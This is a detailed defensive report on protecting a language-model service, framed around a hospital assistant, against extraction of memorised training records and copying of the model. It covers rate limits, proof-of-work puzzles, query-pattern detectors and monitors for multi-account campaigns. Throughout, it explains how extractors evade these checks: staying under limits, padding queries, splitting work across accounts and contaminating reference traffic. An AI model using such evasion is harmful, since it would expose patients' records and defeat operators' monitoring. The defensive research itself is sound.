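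| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, combined | Scale | 13,000 | 4 million input and 800,000 output | $200,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Build | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Launch | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 |

On the lowest of these tiers, a caller could send 4,600 queries with 50-token prompts and 50-token answers in about a minute at OpenAI and just over two at Anthropic. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the queries would cost about $14. Limits of this size would not prevent a caller from extracting a short training passage, though how easily that can be done depends on the model and its safeguards. The limits also serve other purposes; OpenAI says its own protect against overload, keep access fair and help it manage server load.

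OpenAI sets its limits for organisations and projects, Google for projects, and Anthropic for organisations, although Anthropic's customers can set lower limits for parts of their organisation. None of these limits applies to each employee separately. OpenAI therefore advises developers to give each of their own users a daily, weekly or monthly limit, and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. The hospital could require the insurer to do the same for each of its 300 employees.

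### Do rate limits prevent extraction?

The case for relying on rate limits depends on four premises:

1. Extraction takes many more queries than ordinary use.
2. The operator can therefore set a limit that ordinary users never reach but extraction does.
3. The limit applies to everything one person or organisation sends.
4. A caller held to that pace will give up, or the data will lose its value before the caller gets it.

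All four are plausible when an attacker wants to copy a model's abilities, because copying takes a large number of answers and the copy loses value once a better model comes out. They are much less plausible when the attacker wants to extract training records.

An attacker can extract a short target, such as a memorised discharge letter, with few queries. MITRE accepts that query limits may not protect against attacks that need few requests, and OWASP lists low-frequency and single-try attacks among those that a rate limit does not affect. OWASP estimates that attempts to extract sensitive training data may take dozens to hundreds of crafted inputs, and callers can often use standard inputs that already work.

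Heavy but legitimate use makes it hard to set a suitable limit. Suppose the insurer's claims system checks 5,000 bills a day. A limit high enough for that work would also allow 4,600 extraction queries a day. The hospital can set a separate limit for each application and employee so that someone using the trial chatbot can't use the claims system's allowance, but the claims system itself will still need a high limit.

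Some callers can also wait, because a psychiatric diagnosis, unlike a stolen password that its owner can change, may stay sensitive for the patient's whole life. Someone who sends ten queries a day, fewer than a cardiologist would, reaches 4,600 in about 15 months. A caller is more likely to give up when extracting the passage would take 25 years, but in that case the low chance of success per query protects the passage more than the rate limit does.

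Because one caller may have several accounts, OWASP suggests a second cap on total use across all callers. This restricts coordinated accounts even if nobody has linked them, but the hospital has to set the cap above total use on its busiest ordinary day. A single caller could also use up the cap and lock out everyone else, which would be dangerous if doctors depended on the assistant. OWASP lists medical triage as a case where an exception to rate limiting may be justified.

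Rate limits can make it impractical to extract passages that take millions of attempts, provided that the caller cannot use many accounts, but they do not prevent the extraction of records that take only a few attempts.

### What a delay is worth

Rate limits may be useful even if they don't prevent extraction by themselves, because the delay gives the operator time to notice the attempt and makes it more expensive. OWASP takes this view and recommends estimating how many queries an attack needs, then calculating how long the rate limit would delay it. Its example is 10,000 queries at one a minute, which take about seven days. A delay like this may reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, especially if the operator is actively looking for attacks.

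The value of the delay therefore depends on how quickly someone acts. If the hospital blocks a caller after time D, the caller has sent at most B + rD queries. The table shows the chance that the caller already has the passage by then, if each query has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding.

| Time until the hospital blocks the caller | 60 a minute, B = 60 | 20 an hour, B = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 4% |
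| 1 day | Over 99.9% | 39% |
| 1 week | Over 99.9% | 97% |

A strict limit helps a hospital a lot if staff respond within the hour, but very little if they read the logs only once a week. At 60 requests a minute, even an hour is too slow. OWASP says that any breach of a rate limit must create a log entry and may start an investigation. But a caller who stays just under the limit never triggers that entry, so the hospital also needs to examine traffic that stays within the limit.

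The argument about cost is weaker. A rate limit doesn't change the price of a query, so 4,600 queries cost the same over ten days as over an hour. It raises the cost only for a caller who needs more accounts to go faster. Extra accounts can be expensive if each requires a verified identity, and cheap if each requires only an email address.

### Limits that change with the caller

An operator can start with a low limit and raise it as a caller earns trust. Anthropic may place new organisations in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, partly to prevent fraud, and raises the limits as the organisation builds a history. AWS says that payment history and fraudulent use can affect a customer's quotas. OpenAI's tiers depend on credit purchases, and moving up is cheap. According to Cable, an organisation reaches the Build tier after buying $5 of credit and the Grow tier after $500.

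OpenAI also restricts how fast traffic may grow. A customer sending at least a million input tokens a minute should increase that rate by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Faster growth can cause errors even when the customer is within its ordinary limits. This restriction catches sudden surges, but not a caller who works slowly.

Other limits tighten when traffic looks suspicious. OWASP's options include slowing an account, suspending it, watching it more closely and adding noise to its answers. Suppose the hospital halves a flagged caller's refill rate every day. With a bucket of 20 permits and a starting rate of 480 a day, the caller can send no more than

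20 + 480 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 20 + 960 = 980

queries, however long the caller waits. Repeated halving turns a rate limit into a total quota. But it would also leave a wrongly flagged cardiologist with only about 30 queries on the fifth day, fewer than the 40 that the cardiologist normally sends. The hospital would need someone to review flagged staff accounts within a day or two, and might prefer to slow only its outside partners automatically.

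### Charging callers in computing time

An operator can require callers to do more computation for suspicious queries instead of refusing them. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this idea. Before releasing each answer, the system gives the caller's computer a puzzle to solve, a technique that services had already used to stop callers from flooding a server.

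The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without running the function. The caller is given a text and has to find an ending that makes the result start with k zeros. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The server can check a solution by running the function once.

Dziedzic and colleagues set the difficulty of the puzzles by estimating how much each answer reveals about the training data. They trained a group of models on the operator's data and compared their votes on each query. If nearly all the models agree, the answer depends little on particular training examples and so reveals little about them. If they disagree, it reveals more. The system adds up these estimates for each caller and compares the total with that of an ordinary user who has sent the same number of queries. The puzzles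 get harder as the gap grows.

They tested this on image classifiers, against callers trying to copy the model. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Caller | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 65.7% |
| Copier with the same kind of photographs | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
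| Copier with photographs from another collection | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Copier with synthetic images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The puzzles slowed the copier that sent unrelated photographs by a factor of about 160, but they hardly affected the ordinary user or the most successful copier, whose queries resembled ordinary ones. They would hardly slow the insurer either, because its questions about real patients' bills look just like its normal work.

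The method also gives an advantage to callers with faster computers, who solve the puzzles sooner, and the computation uses energy for no other benefit. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that using several accounts would not help an extractor if each puzzle's difficulty depended only on the current query instead of the account's total leakage, but they left that version for future work. The difficulty is calculated from votes among a few fixed classes, so a model that writes free text would need a different measure of leakage.

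### What experiments have measured

The extraction studies described so far do not isolate the effect of a rate limit. Liu and colleagues suggest slowing or blocking callers whose queries look like probes, if the operator can trace queries to individuals, but they did not test this. They tested API limits on token probabilities, not on query rates. Dziedzic and colleagues measured delays, but for copying image classifiers.

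Researchers can work out the effect of a total quota by counting the passages they can extract from a model with a given number of queries. The effect of a rate limit is harder to measure in a laboratory, because it depends on how long real callers persist, how many accounts they can get and how soon the operator notices them. The hospital can calculate the delay from its own settings, but it has to estimate these other factors.

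## Detecting extraction from query patterns

A caller can extract data while staying within every rate limit, so the hospital also has to examine what callers ask. Each query may look harmless on its own. A cardiologist might ask the assistant to finish a half-written discharge letter, and so might someone trying to recover an old one. The hospital therefore has to look at a caller's queries together to decide whether the caller is systematically extracting data.

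Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, treat this as a statistical test on a batch of queries. If P_b is the distribution of benign traffic, P_a the distribution of extraction queries, and ρ the share of extraction queries in the batch, then the batch comes from

(1 − ρ)P_b + ρP_a

A good detector flags most batches in which ρ is above zero and very few in which it is zero. Its false-positive rate is the share of benign batches it flags. A batch can hold one session, one account's queries or the traffic of many accounts, so the same rate can mean very different numbers of wrongly accused people.

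### Signals of extraction

Several patterns can suggest extraction, but each also occurs in ordinary work at the hospital.

| Signal | Training data extraction | Model extraction | Ordinary use that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| High volume | Sometimes; a short record may take only a few queries | Usually | The insurer's claims system checks 5,000 bills a day |
| Repeated templates | Often, once a caller finds a prompt that works | Often | Claims software words every request the same way |
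| Even coverage of a topic | Only if the caller wants a whole collection | Usually, because the copy has to handle every kind of question | The university team works through a list of heart conditions |
| Requests to continue known text | Often | Rarely | A doctor finishes a letter |
| Many attempts at one target | Often | Rarely | A psychiatrist asks follow-up questions about one patient |

Ahmed and colleagues sent 5,179 altered requests to GPT-4.1, all aimed at the same target. Someone copying the model's abilities would instead send requests on many topics.

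Most published detectors look for model extraction, so their results are weak evidence of how well the hospital would notice someone recovering a single letter from the training records. Because the hospital holds those records, it could count how many words in each account's answers match them exactly. The count would miss paraphrases, and the program doing the matching would need access to every record. The detectors described below do not compare answers with training records.

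### PRADA and SEAT

Early detectors protected image classifiers, which assign each picture to a class such as "stop sign". Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed a test of how one caller's queries relate to each other:

1. When a caller sends an image, PRADA finds the most similar image it has stored from that caller in the same predicted class, and measures the distance between the two.
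2. It adds this distance to a list. If the distance is large enough, it also stores the new image for later comparisons.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, it drops extreme values and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W. This lies between 0 and 1, and falls as the distances depart from a bell curve.
4. If W is below a chosen threshold, PRADA flags the caller.

The distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and the distances between images that ordinary users submitted often did too. At the time, attackers trying to copy a model made many of their queries by altering earlier images by a fixed amount, so the same few distances kept recurring.

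On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA flagged two attacks within 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a model that reads traffic signs, the threshold that avoided false alarms missed one attack. A stricter threshold caught it after 440 queries but raised many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed each sign 30 times as it approached. A psychiatrist's questions would cluster in a similar way, with several about one patient and then several about the next.

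Juuti and colleagues estimated that a copier could hide the pattern by adding harmless queries, but would have to send about four to eleven times as many queries in total. PRADA also examines each caller separately, so it can miss an extraction spread over several accounts.

SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) uses a trained encoder to recognise similar images and flags accounts that send too many similar pairs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) explains that SEAT relies on a difference between how extraction queries resemble each other and how benign queries do. In the original tests, SEAT wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts.

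Later studies found limits in both methods. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA could not reliably detect copiers who sent natural photographs from another collection. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested both detectors against six attacks on four image models. With batches of 50 queries, PRADA caught no attack batches and SEAT caught at most 43%. With batches of 500, PRADA caught at least 97% of batches from the two attacks that altered existing images, but at most 39% from the other four. It also wrongly flagged 36% of benign batches on one model. SEAT's detection rate at this batch size ranged from zero to 91%.

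Yao and colleagues' detector, FDINet, compares the model's internal response to each image with its responses to typical training images. Using 50 queries, it caught between 80% and 100% of the attacks, and it wrongly flagged at most 4.1% of benign traffic. It did worst when the copier's images overlapped with the training data. This is a serious weakness for the hospital, because someone trying to extract a patient's letter will often send text that closely resembles the training records.

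Neither older method transferred well to text. When Liu and colleagues applied the original procedures to language-model queries, both detectors did about as well as picking users at random. PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign users and 49.0% of extractors, while SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign users and 15.0% of extractors.

### Comparing a window of traffic with benign traffic

Liu and colleagues' detector tests whether a batch of queries, which they call a traffic window, differs as a whole from past benign traffic. It converts each query into an embedding, then compares the window with benign batches of the same size using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

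MMD compares how similar queries are within each batch with how similar they are across the two batches. If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, a query resembles those in the other batch about as much as those in its own, and the result is close to zero. For a benign batch X of m queries and a window Y of n queries, the squared MMD is

MMD²(X, Y) = [1/(m(m−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

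The similarity score k is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the benign batch, 0.62 within the window and 0.58 between them. The result is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.06. Whether 0.06 is suspicious depends on how much benign batches differ from each other.

The threshold therefore comes from benign traffic alone, and an operator can set it without examples of attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs of benign batches, computed the MMD for each pair and took the 95th percentile. To score a new window, they averaged its MMD against 20 benign batches.

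A threshold set at the 95th percentile of single comparisons flagged 0.3% of benign windows. The rate was probably below 5% because each window's score was an average of 20 comparisons, which varies less than a single comparison. With one comparison per window, the false-positive rate was 5.3%.

The tests covered 14 pairings of extraction queries with benign ones, in windows of 1,500 queries. The extraction queries included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The tests also included six other detectors, adapted to the same task. The table shows the share of windows each detector flagged.

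| Detector | Benign windows wrongly flagged | 5% extraction queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
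| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far each query lies from the centre of benign traffic, allowing for that traffic's normal spread. It did better than MMD when only 5% of the queries were extraction, but it wrongly flagged far more benign windows. Lowering MMD's threshold can also make it more sensitive. In tests on five of the pairings, lowering it to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% extraction share from 74.4% to 83.6%, and the false-positive rate from zero to 1.6%.

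The 0.3% false-alarm rate comes from about 2,100 benign windows, roughly six of which were wrongly flagged. In each pairing, the benign queries came from one or two public datasets, such as film reviews or news articles. Hospital traffic would be more varied and would change over time, for example when a new clinic opened.

### How small an extraction the test can see

At a 5% share, a window of 1,500 queries contains 75 extraction queries. Someone who recovers a discharge letter in four queries would contribute less than 0.3% of the window, far below the smallest share that Liu and colleagues tested. The 480 continuation queries sent to Claude for the Harry Potter book would make up about a third of a window, but Liu and colleagues did not test such queries.

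Smaller windows make a diluted extraction harder to detect. In the five-pairing tests, windows of 100 queries caught only 1.2% of cases at a 5% share and 4.8% at a 10% share. But a cardiologist who asks 40 questions a day would take more than seven working weeks to fill a window of 1,500. The hospital could pool several doctors' queries to fill it sooner, but a flag would then identify the group and not the person responsible. Small windows are still useful for single accounts that send mostly extraction queries, because the test detected those accounts almost every time.

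The researchers also tried extraction queries chosen to resemble benign traffic more closely. On one film-review task, this lowered the detection rate from 84% to 70% for windows with 5% extraction queries, but the detector still flagged every window with at least 10%. The disguise also reduced the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%, though that loss may not matter to a caller who wants only one memorised letter.

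The test works badly if extraction queries get into the supposedly benign traffic that sets the threshold:

| Extraction queries in the benign reference traffic | Benign windows wrongly flagged | Detection at a 5% share | Detection at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

If 5% of the reference traffic is extraction, the detector treats that mixture as normal. It then passes windows with the same share of extraction, and clean windows look unusual. The hospital should build its reference set from accounts whose work it can verify and check new traffic before adding it, because the detector could otherwise learn to accept an extraction already under way.

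### Scores that build up over a session

A session score fits the hospital's problem better because it can detect many attempts at one target. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a score for callers trying to recover an operator's hidden instructions. Its system, AdvGuard, examines queries before they reach the model.

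A classifier first rates each query separately and blocks obvious attempts. AdvGuard then links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the similarity is high enough. Linked queries form groups, and the score of a group C is the sum of the similarities w on its links:

s_C = Σ w(qᵢ, qⱼ), over all linked pairs in C

AdvGuard's score rises when a user repeatedly rewords one request. Legitimate work such as editing a letter also raises it, so AdvGuard uses the score only to find unusual groups of queries. A small neural network then examines how the queries in a group are linked, for example whether each resembles the one before it or many resemble a single earlier query. If the network classifies the group as extraction, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

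On everyday conversations from the WildChat collection mixed with attacks, each stage improved the result.

| Stages in use | Benign queries wrongly flagged | Attack queries caught |
|---|---|---|
| Single-query classifier | 18.3% | 69% |
| With the group score | 6.7% | 100% |
| With the neural network as well | 3.2% | 100% |

Across streams built from single questions, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of benign ones. In live tests against two attacks that adapted to its refusals, callers recovered the exact hidden instructions in at most 1% of cases, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence.

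A false-positive rate of 3.4% per query would be hard for a doctor to tolerate. A cardiologist who asks 40 questions a day could expect more than one false alarm daily, and a single alarm could end the session.

AdvGuard also needs at least 30 linked queries before it uses the group score, and it clears its records periodically, for example every 24 hours. An attacker who needs only four queries to extract a letter would finish long before AdvGuard used the score. A caller who sends ten queries a day would never reach 30 before a daily reset. The single-query classifier still applies in both cases, but Nayan and colleagues trained it to recognise requests for hidden instructions. They suggest that their approach could extend to data exfiltration, though their main experiments do not cover it.

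### Planted decoys

An operator can also make suspected copiers waste their queries. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes Knowledge Trap, which adds references to decoy concepts to the answers in suspicious sessions. The decoys are true but of little use, such as obsolete medical theories. Some copying programs choose their next question from terms in the previous answer, so they follow one decoy to the next and use up their query budget.

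The system gives each query a suspicion score based on its length, on words such as "define" and "explain", and on how long the session has lasted. The session-length part of the score depends on the caller's total query budget, which a real operator would have to guess.

With the score threshold at 0.6, the system flagged a copier by the fifth query and did not flag any of 8,242 benign test questions. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 made the system wrongly flag 1.3% of benign questions, while raising it to 0.7 meant it took 115 queries to flag the copier. Among heavy legitimate users, the score exceeded 0.57 in up to 5% of cases, so some came close to triggering the decoys.

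Dai and Dong measured how often the copy gave the same answer as the original model on medical, financial and legal questions. After 500 queries, decoys reduced average agreement from 44.0% to 37.8%, and from 62.3% to 54.1% on one set of medical questions. The copy therefore kept most of its agreement with the original, although in a separate medical test decoys took up about 90% of the queries sent after detection. One possible explanation is that the copying model could already answer many of the questions.

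Decoys had almost no effect on copiers who chose their questions in advance. They also lost most of their effect when a copier divided the same 500 queries among 20 sessions, with medical agreement falling by 1.1 points instead of 8.2.

For training records, the hospital could use a different kind of decoy, an invented patient in a document store. No doctor has a reason to ask about this patient, so a request by name would be good evidence that someone was working through the files. A search for everyone with a certain diagnosis might return the invented patient to an honest researcher, so the hospital would have to exclude decoys from such searches and from its statistics.

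### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false positives if extraction is rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 50 belong to extractors, and its detector wrongly flags 0.3% of benign accounts. It will flag about 300 benign accounts and at most 50 extractors, so at best about one flag in seven will be correct.

If π is the share of accounts that are extracting, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

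πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If the proportion of extractors is π = 0.0005, the detection rate is d = 1 and the false-positive rate is f = 0.003, 14% of flags are correct. If the detector catches only 59% of extractors, this falls to about 9%. The next table assumes that the detector catches all 50 extractors.

| Benign accounts wrongly flagged | Wrongful flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
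| 3% | About 3,000 | 2% |
| 1% | About 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.3% | About 300 | 14% |
| 0.05% | About 50 | 50% |
| 0.01% | About 10 | 83% |

This calculation applies the 0.3% rate per account, but Liu and colleagues measured it per window. An account that fills ten windows a month has ten chances of a false alarm. If those chances were independent, about 3% of innocent accounts, or roughly 3,000, would be flagged at least once a month. The number could be lower because the same unusual accounts would probably trigger repeated alarms.

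A second, independent check can remove most wrongful flags. If it confirms 90% of the extractors and 5% of the innocent accounts among the original 350 flags, about 45 correct flags and 15 wrongful ones remain, so three in four are correct. Two detectors that both respond to repeated wording would help less, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

The hospital has an easier task than a large provider. With 500 staff accounts and a false-positive rate of 0.3% per account, it would expect one or two wrongful flags in each round of checks, few enough for someone to investigate each one properly.

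### What should follow a flag

If six in seven flagged accounts are innocent, the operator should not suspend accounts automatically. Liu and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, human review before any enforcement, and a clear way for users to appeal.

A reviewer at the hospital can compare the queries with the caller's work. Sixty questions about one patient are easy to explain if the patient is on the cardiologist's ward that week. It is harder to explain why an insurance employee would ask about 200 people the company doesn't insure. These checks use appointment lists and customer records, so they depend little on the wording that triggered the flag.

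During the review, the hospital could slow an outside partner's queries, but it should leave a doctor's access in place unless there is stronger evidence, such as a request for the invented patient. If the reviewer confirms an extraction, the hospital can revoke the key, use the logs to identify which records the answers exposed, and lower the quota for similar accounts.

Juuti and colleagues suggest misleading flagged callers by returning the second or third most likely class, which would make the copied model less accurate. That may be acceptable for a service that labels holiday photographs, but a wrongly flagged cardiologist could receive a false diagnosis. Dai and Dong's decoys are true, but a doctor in a hurry would still have to read past an obsolete theory in an answer about a patient.

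### The privacy cost of watching queries

To compare a caller's queries over time, an operator has to store the queries or data derived from them. Juuti and colleagues estimate that PRADA would store 1 to 30 megabytes of images for a caller who sends 6,000 queries. At the hospital, the stored queries would contain patients' histories and doctors' unconfirmed suspicions, so the log and any embeddings made from it need the same permission labels as the records they concern.

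Flagged queries may expose psychiatric data, so whoever reviews them needs clearance for that data. This makes the patient-safety officer a better choice than a general security team, because review by a general team would give more people access to the data the system is meant to keep from leaking.

Liu and colleagues advise operators to collect as little data as possible, restrict access to the logs and limit how long they keep them. Some detectors, such as *SAME* (2023), need no query history. *SAME* examines each image on its own, testing how well a separate model can reconstruct it and how much the prediction then changes. But a detector without a history cannot count repeated attempts at one patient's record.

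Short retention has a similar drawback. If the hospital deletes everything after a day, it cannot recognise a caller who asks ten questions about the same patient every day for a month. It could instead keep a daily count for each account and patient, with a code in place of the patient's name, and delete the text of unflagged queries after a few days. Anyone who could reverse the code could still see which doctor asked about which patient, so the hospital should store the key separately and require a second person's approval to use it.

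## Extraction spread over many accounts

A detector that counts each account's queries separately misses most of an extraction spread over several accounts. Extracting a passage that has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing per query takes 4,600 queries. Split among 460 accounts, that is ten queries each, a quarter of what a cardiologist sends in a day. Every account stays within its limit, and its queries look ordinary on their own. To detect the extraction, the operator has to work out that the accounts belong together.

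### Why false identities are hard to rule out

Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied it in peer-to-peer networks, where computers deal with each other without a central operator. A computer in such a network can test a newcomer directly or rely on participants it has already accepted.

A provider can test newcomers itself by giving each one a task that uses up a computer's resources, such as a puzzle of the kind Dziedzic and colleagues used. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ⌊ρ⌋ participants (ρ rounded down). That limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can create any number of identities by using the same computer to solve each one's puzzle in turn.

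Relying on other participants to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs q vouchers, an attacker who controls q accepted identities can vouch for any number of new ones. An attacker with a single weak computer can also obtain multiple identities if the honest participants run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants and a requirement of ten vouchers, that attacker can obtain 100 identities.

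Douceur concludes that only a trusted authority can reliably prevent Sybil attacks, because no large network could equalise everyone's resources and test everyone at once. An API provider can act as that authority, but it needs evidence of identity from somewhere other than the accounts. If it allows one account per phone number, for example, it relies on phone companies to keep numbers scarce. Douceur warns that such checks can fail when the outside system they rely on changes.

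*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice, this takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive at scale, and the authority that issues identities must also revoke lost and stolen ones. The hospital already meets its staff when it hires them, and it can count all the insurer's queries under one contract. A public provider that opens accounts for anyone with an email address knows much less about who holds each account.

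### Ordinary users also act in groups

If registration details don't link the accounts, the provider still has their queries. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested how much a provider can learn from queries alone about accounts that work together. The October study used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and treated each anonymised network address as an account. Khilar developed a query monitor on about one million user messages from 98,331 addresses, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks of data that weren't used in development.

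Khilar added simulated campaigns to this traffic. Each campaign's 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, and each account was about as active as an ordinary one. The goal was to copy a model's skills, mainly in mathematics, so the results concern model extraction, not the recovery of training records.

The most robust version of the monitor works in four steps:

1. It converts each account's queries into embeddings and summarises how they differ from the previous four weeks' traffic. For account a, the result is a list of numbers, y_a.
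2. It subtracts the week's average difference, then compares the direction of every pair of accounts:

   r_ab = (y_a · y_b) / (‖y_a‖ ‖y_b‖)

This is 1 if both accounts differ from normal traffic in the same direction, and near 0 if their differences are unrelated.
3. It selects the group of accounts whose directions agree most and scores how strongly their queries concentrate on a topic.
4. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than about 99% of the scores from past weeks.

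Comparing the directions in which accounts differ from normal traffic helps when a campaign pads its queries with ordinary ones. If half of an account's questions are about mathematics and half are ordinary, it differs from normal traffic about half as much as if all its questions were about mathematics, but in the same direction. A monitor that gives more weight to large differences may miss this account and flag someone who asks only about chemistry homework.

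Some benign groups will also have high scores. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send the same template from several accounts. At the hospital, a new drug warning could lead 30 doctors to ask about the same drug in one week. A campaign can be detected only if its score exceeds that of the most coordinated group of ordinary users, a threshold Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier.

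A provider can measure this barrier without seeing any campaign, but has to keep measuring it because it can change. On one scale, where 1 means that accounts are no more coordinated than chance, WildChat's ordinary users scored 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones.

### When a campaign behaves like a benign group

Suppose a benign group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of ordinary weeks, independently of what everyone else does. A week with the campaign then looks the same as an ordinary week with that group. For any monitor with a false-alarm rate of at most α,

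Pr[alarm | campaign] = Pr[alarm | benign group] ≤ Pr[alarm in an ordinary week] / π ≤ α/π

Suppose the monitor may raise false alarms in at most α = 1% of ordinary weeks, and the benign group appears in π = 10% of them. In 1,000 ordinary weeks, that allows about 10 false alarms, and the group appears in about 100 weeks. Even if all 10 alarms fall in those 100 weeks, the monitor flags the group only 10% of the time. Because it can't distinguish the campaign from the group, it also catches the campaign at most 10% of the time. If the group appears in only 1% of weeks, the bound is 100%, so it doesn't limit detection.

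No analysis of the same queries can exceed this bound, so the provider needs other evidence that differs between the two groups, such as who pays for the accounts. Services that forward real customers' requests may come close to this case, but Khilar did not simulate such a service.

Imperfect imitation may only delay detection. If weekly scores are independent and the campaign continues, the best test needs on average about

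ln(1/α) / D

weeks, where D measures how much the scores with a campaign differ from those without one. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, this is about nine weeks. If the campaign imitates ordinary users well enough to halve D, the test needs about 18 weeks.

Nine weeks is a long time for someone extracting a training record. Khilar calculates that, in traffic like WildChat's, a caller could send about 51 more mathematics questions over 12 weeks than ordinary users would before a monitor had enough evidence, even if the monitor were ideal and knew which accounts to watch. That is very few queries for copying a skill, but it could be enough to recover a memorised discharge letter.

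### What the monitor caught

The table shows results from the 17 later weeks. The first two detectors are other versions of the monitor. One gives more weight to accounts with large differences, and the other scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score. Half of the prompts in the padded campaigns were ordinary.

| Detector | Accounts in each test | Benign traffic wrongly flagged | Plain campaigns caught | Padded campaigns caught |
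|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by size of difference | 64–252 | 1.8% | 86% | 0% |
| Up to 20 groups | 64–252 | 1.9% | 97% | 0% |
| Direction only | 64–252 | 1.9% | 100% | 50–57% |
| Direction only, with another embedding model | 64–252 | 0.3% | 100% | 89% |
| Direction only, all accounts in the week | 260–469 | 0.5% | 100% | 96% |

The monitor detected plain campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks. Only the direction-based version caught any padded campaigns, detecting them in 50% to 96% of weeks. In the development weeks, monitors that judged accounts separately caught at most 1% of plain mathematics campaigns. Liu and colleagues' MMD test caught 60% of them but also flagged 11.6% of benign traffic.

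The false-alarm rates are about twice the 1% target in the main tests. With a false-alarm rate of 1.9%, an operator that ran the monitor once a week would get about one false alarm a year. This rate is an imprecise estimate, though, because the study had only 17 independent weeks of data.

These results don't carry over to a large provider. The 50 campaign accounts made up between 14% and 50% of each test population, but they would be only 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. In populations of up to 10,000 accounts, the detector increasingly selected benign groups instead of the campaign's accounts, which would still have scored above the threshold if selected. The hospital's 500 staff accounts are closer to the sizes tested, but ten employees working together would make up only 2% of them.

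The monitor detects accounts that share an unusual topic, so it can also flag groups that are not extracting the model. In the development weeks, groups that ran a public mathematics test from 3 or 10 accounts triggered it 79% to 80% of the time, about as often as distillation campaigns did. Such groups could be customers deciding which model to buy.

Like the MMD test, the monitor depends on clean reference traffic. When campaign traffic had already built up during the weeks used to set the threshold, the direction-based version caught 32% of plain campaigns instead of 98%, and the 20-group version caught none. Khilar considers this the most serious threat to every detector in the study and advises providers to keep an older, frozen set of reference traffic alongside the current one.

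### What undetected campaigns gained

To test whether undetected campaigns were worth running, Khilar trained a small model on the answers each would have collected. The model had 360 million parameters and could solve only 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems.

| Campaign of about 3,000 queries | Gain in percentage points | Result of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.4 | All three detectors usually caught it |
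| Half ordinary prompts | 7.6 | Only the direction-based detector caught it |
| Problems reworded to match real users' questions | 4.4 | Evaded every detector |
| Real users' questions, with more mathematics than usual | 2.2 | Evaded every detector |

The best undetected campaign gained 42% as much as the plain one. It was limited by a shortage of questions that were both useful for training and hard to distinguish from real users' questions. A service that forwards customers' requests would not have this shortage.

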